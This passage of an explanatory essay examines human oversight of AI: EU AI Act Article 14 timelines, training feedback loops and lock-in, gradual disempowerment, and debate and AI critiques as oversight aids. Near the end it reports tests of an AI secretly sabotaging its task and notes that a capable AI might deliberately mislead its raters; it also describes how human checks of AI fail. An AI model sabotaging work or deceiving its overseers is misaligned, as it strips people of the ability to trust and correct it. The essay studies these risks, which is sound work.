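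These requirements do not apply yet. In 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the rules for systems such as Marta's from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

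Companies also don't know exactly what they will have to do. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. A company that follows such standards can presume it complies with the Act, so the standards will largely determine what effective oversight means in practice. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time.

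Article 14 gives overseers the power to disagree, but it does little to ensure they have a view of their own. It doesn't generally require them to judge a case before seeing the system's answer. The main exception is remote identification of people by their faces or other bodily features, where at least two people must usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Awareness of automation bias also offers little protection, judging by the trained doctors and the co-writing experiments. In those experiments, warnings about biased suggestions made no measurable difference. The Act's high-risk rules also wouldn't normally cover the ordinary writing assistant Marta uses when forming her opinions.

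### Models that learn from text they helped to write

Developers train language models on text from many people, then adjust the models using people's ratings of their answers. Developers treat both the text and the ratings as evidence of what people know, believe and want. As models phrase more of what people write, this evidence increasingly reflects the models themselves.

Suppose the museum asks ten employees what they think of the shortlisting system, and all ten let the same chatbot phrase their replies. The chatbot tends to bring up transparency, so eight employees send replies asking for more of it. The company that makes the system counts eight people who care about transparency and trains the next version to talk about it more. When the museum repeats the survey, the chatbot brings up transparency again, and by then some employees may believe the point was their own.

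The evidence for this loop is uneven. Experiments show that AI suggestions change what people write and, to a lesser extent, what they believe. Researchers know less about how much AI-worded text reaches later models and how strongly it affects them, since developers can filter their training data.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives one example of a model's output returning through training data. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, defensive personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations and newspapers wrote about them, and these texts became training data. Users could later get other companies' models to behave like Sydney with a few lines of instructions. Thousands of people discussed Sydney, which is not true of a phrase that Marta accepts in an email.

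Recording where claims come from could weaken this feedback loop. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) reports training models to give less weight to repeated claims that add no new evidence. In a simulation where people passed the models' own claims back to them, this training reduced three measures of drift and error by 65% to 91%. But the method needed a record of each claim's source. A sentence that a person accepts from an assistant has no such record, and the person may soon forget where it came from.

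### A model of lock-in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) works out mathematically when such a loop would trap a whole population in a false belief. Lock-in here means that one set of ideas becomes dominant and stays dominant, while the alternatives shrink or disappear.

In their model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making measurements, which are correct on average but contain random errors. People also learn the AI's estimate, and the AI learns theirs. Everyone gives more weight to more confident estimates, but may discount the confidence others report. The AI multiplies each person's stated confidence by λ₁, and each person multiplies the AI's by λ₂. A value of 1 means counting the other's confidence in full, and 0.1 means counting a tenth of it.

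The people treat the AI as an independent source, although it partly repeats what they told it. If the AI's confidence rises by one unit, each person's confidence rises by λ₂, and the AI adds λ₁ of each person's increase to its own confidence. Its confidence therefore rises by a further (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, although nobody has learned anything new. If this number is below 1, the repeated increases shrink and everyone eventually reaches the true value. If it is above 1, they grow each round and outweigh new measurements, so the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens whenever λ₁ and λ₂ both exceed 0.1.

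This mathematical result holds if its assumptions do. In the basic version, people never talk to each other, realise that the AI is learning from them or trust it less. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and abilities that models develop without human data could counteract the effect. The result also shows only that the group will miss the true value, not by how much, and the harm from its misplaced certainty depends on the size of the error.

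The paper also reports simulations with 100 artificial agents, all played by a small language model. The agents started with opinions from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that summarised the whole group's views. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the process can happen in ordinary language, but the agents were told to trust the authority and got no new evidence, so people may be harder to sway.

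The data from real users are mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over roughly a year and measured the variety of users' messages on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. When the service switched to a newer version of a model, the trend in variety turned downwards in all three cases they could test. A separate analysis of the heaviest users also pointed to less variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

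Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, because other things may have changed at the same time. They also measured what users wrote about rather than what users believed, and a person can ask fewer questions about religion without changing her faith.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that people could lose control over their societies without any AI system seizing power. This is an argument about the future, not a finding. They start from the idea that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people influence beyond voting or boycotts. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, institutions will need people less and may drift from what people want.

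They also argue that losses in one area would spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for people to resist. Eventually, people might be unable to influence anything important or even secure their basic needs.

Letting AI phrase one's thoughts plays a small part in this argument. Kulveit and colleagues mention that models already guide what people create by suggesting phrasings, and that culture may come to depend less on human minds. People who can't tell their own wishes from a model's suggestions would also be slower to notice that institutions were ignoring them. But even people who know their own minds could lose influence if nobody needed their labour, and protecting self-knowledge would not prevent that.

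*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption has held up well so far. It seems less certain that institutions would abandon people they came to need less, since voters could use the power they still have to demand a share of the wealth and a say in decisions. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could coordinate in time, and they concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

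### AI that helps people find flaws

AI can also improve oversight by pointing out problems that people would miss. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer and people could question it, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

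The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be recovery from an unlucky start. Still, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar advantage for debate. People judging claims about COVID-19 were more accurate and better calibrated after a debate than after hearing one AI adviser, even when they began with strong beliefs.

Other studies are less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found no overall benefit from several simple ways of helping people check an AI, although in one of their two studies, showing people arguments for both answers helped when the AI was wrong. They also reanalysed data from earlier work with more optimistic results and concluded that the participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not. That advantage will shrink as models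 improve.

How well people check AI output seems to depend a great deal on what the AI shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. On the sentences where an AI fact-checker was least sure, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Seeing the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found raised this to 73.3%. When people also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unaided people on the sentences it had misjudged. Showing them two opposing AI arguments had no clear effect.

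Even the evidence stopped helping once people had more practice. They had become better at the task, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. Help that suits beginners may therefore hinder people with experience.

AI critics also miss some serious flaws. *Tampered ML* (2026) reports that leading models often failed to spot one that researchers had planted in one of two otherwise matching research proposals. The models favoured detailed and conventional designs, even when those features contained the flaw. Reading the same AI critique may also make reviewers' judgments more alike. In a very small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers who read the same AI critique of a paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

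This is a good argument against the view that people should oversee AI without its help. But the most useful help in these studies gave people evidence or opposing arguments and let them decide, much as scaffolding does for a writer.

### Leaving it to institutions

Societies keep powerful organisations in check through courts, auditors, journalists and elections, so they don't rely on any one person's self-knowledge. If Marta overlooks a mistake, a colleague may see it, or a rejected applicant may complain. So even if AI makes many people slightly worse at judging for themselves, institutions might compensate.

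A group of reviewers can catch an AI system's mistakes well if the reviewers' own mistakes are independent. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of the system's mistakes, and the majority decides. The group misses only about 10% if their misses are unrelated, but 20% if all three always miss the same mistakes, in which case the two extra reviewers add nothing.

The results on debate fit this reasoning. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate votes after a debate, giving more weight to confident people, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. AI reviewers can't easily replace a varied group of people, because models often make similar mistakes. *JABER* (2026) notes that several AI judges may provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests, especially if they share training data or come from the same model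 family.

Institutions can therefore tolerate many people with poor self-knowledge, but they cope less well when everyone gets their wording from the same few models. For example, Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts, publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes that AI could draft and polish notes for human writers, but warns that this might make their styles and voices more alike. If it also made their opinions more alike, agreement between them would be weaker evidence that a note is helpful.

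### When AI knows better

AI already outperforms experts in some fields, where an unaided human check adds little. Suppose the shortlisting system made mistakes in 1% of cases, Marta still made them in 20%, and their mistakes were unrelated. Out of 1,000 applications, she would catch 8 of its 10 mistakes and object to 198 correct decisions. Xu and colleagues found something similar in practice. Even when they used people's answers only where these seemed more reliable than the model's, accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

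It matters less if people lose the ability to check a calculation that AI gets right far more often than they do. But there are exceptions. In Xu and colleagues' tests of whether an AI was secretly sabotaging its task, people noticed signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the model was better at spotting sabotage hidden in routine operations. Jain and colleagues add that a very capable AI might deliberately mislead the people who rate it, so skill alone isn't a reason to trust it.

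The argument is much weaker for questions about what people want. The system may predict better than Marta which applicant will stay for five years, but someone has to decide whether the museum should prefer that applicant to one who is wonderful with children. Jain and colleagues write that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences.

That goes too far, because people make mistakes about themselves. They choose posters they later like less, and they defend opinions they never held. A model that had read years of Marta's emails might well predict better than she could whether she would regret a choice. But there is little evidence that models can do this from a short text. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, asked models to judge whether a reply in an online debate had changed the mind of the person who started it. The models'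 agreement with what those people said was between 0.08 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other people might also guess poorly from a single message.

Even a perfect prediction would not settle every question about what Marta wants. Moran argues that a person who asks what she wants is sometimes still making up her mind. In that case, she has no finished preference for a model to discover. She can use a model to learn what each choice would lead to and to recall what she has valued before. But if the museum asks what kind of colleague she wants and she sends the model's answer unread, the museum learns only what the model predicted she would say.
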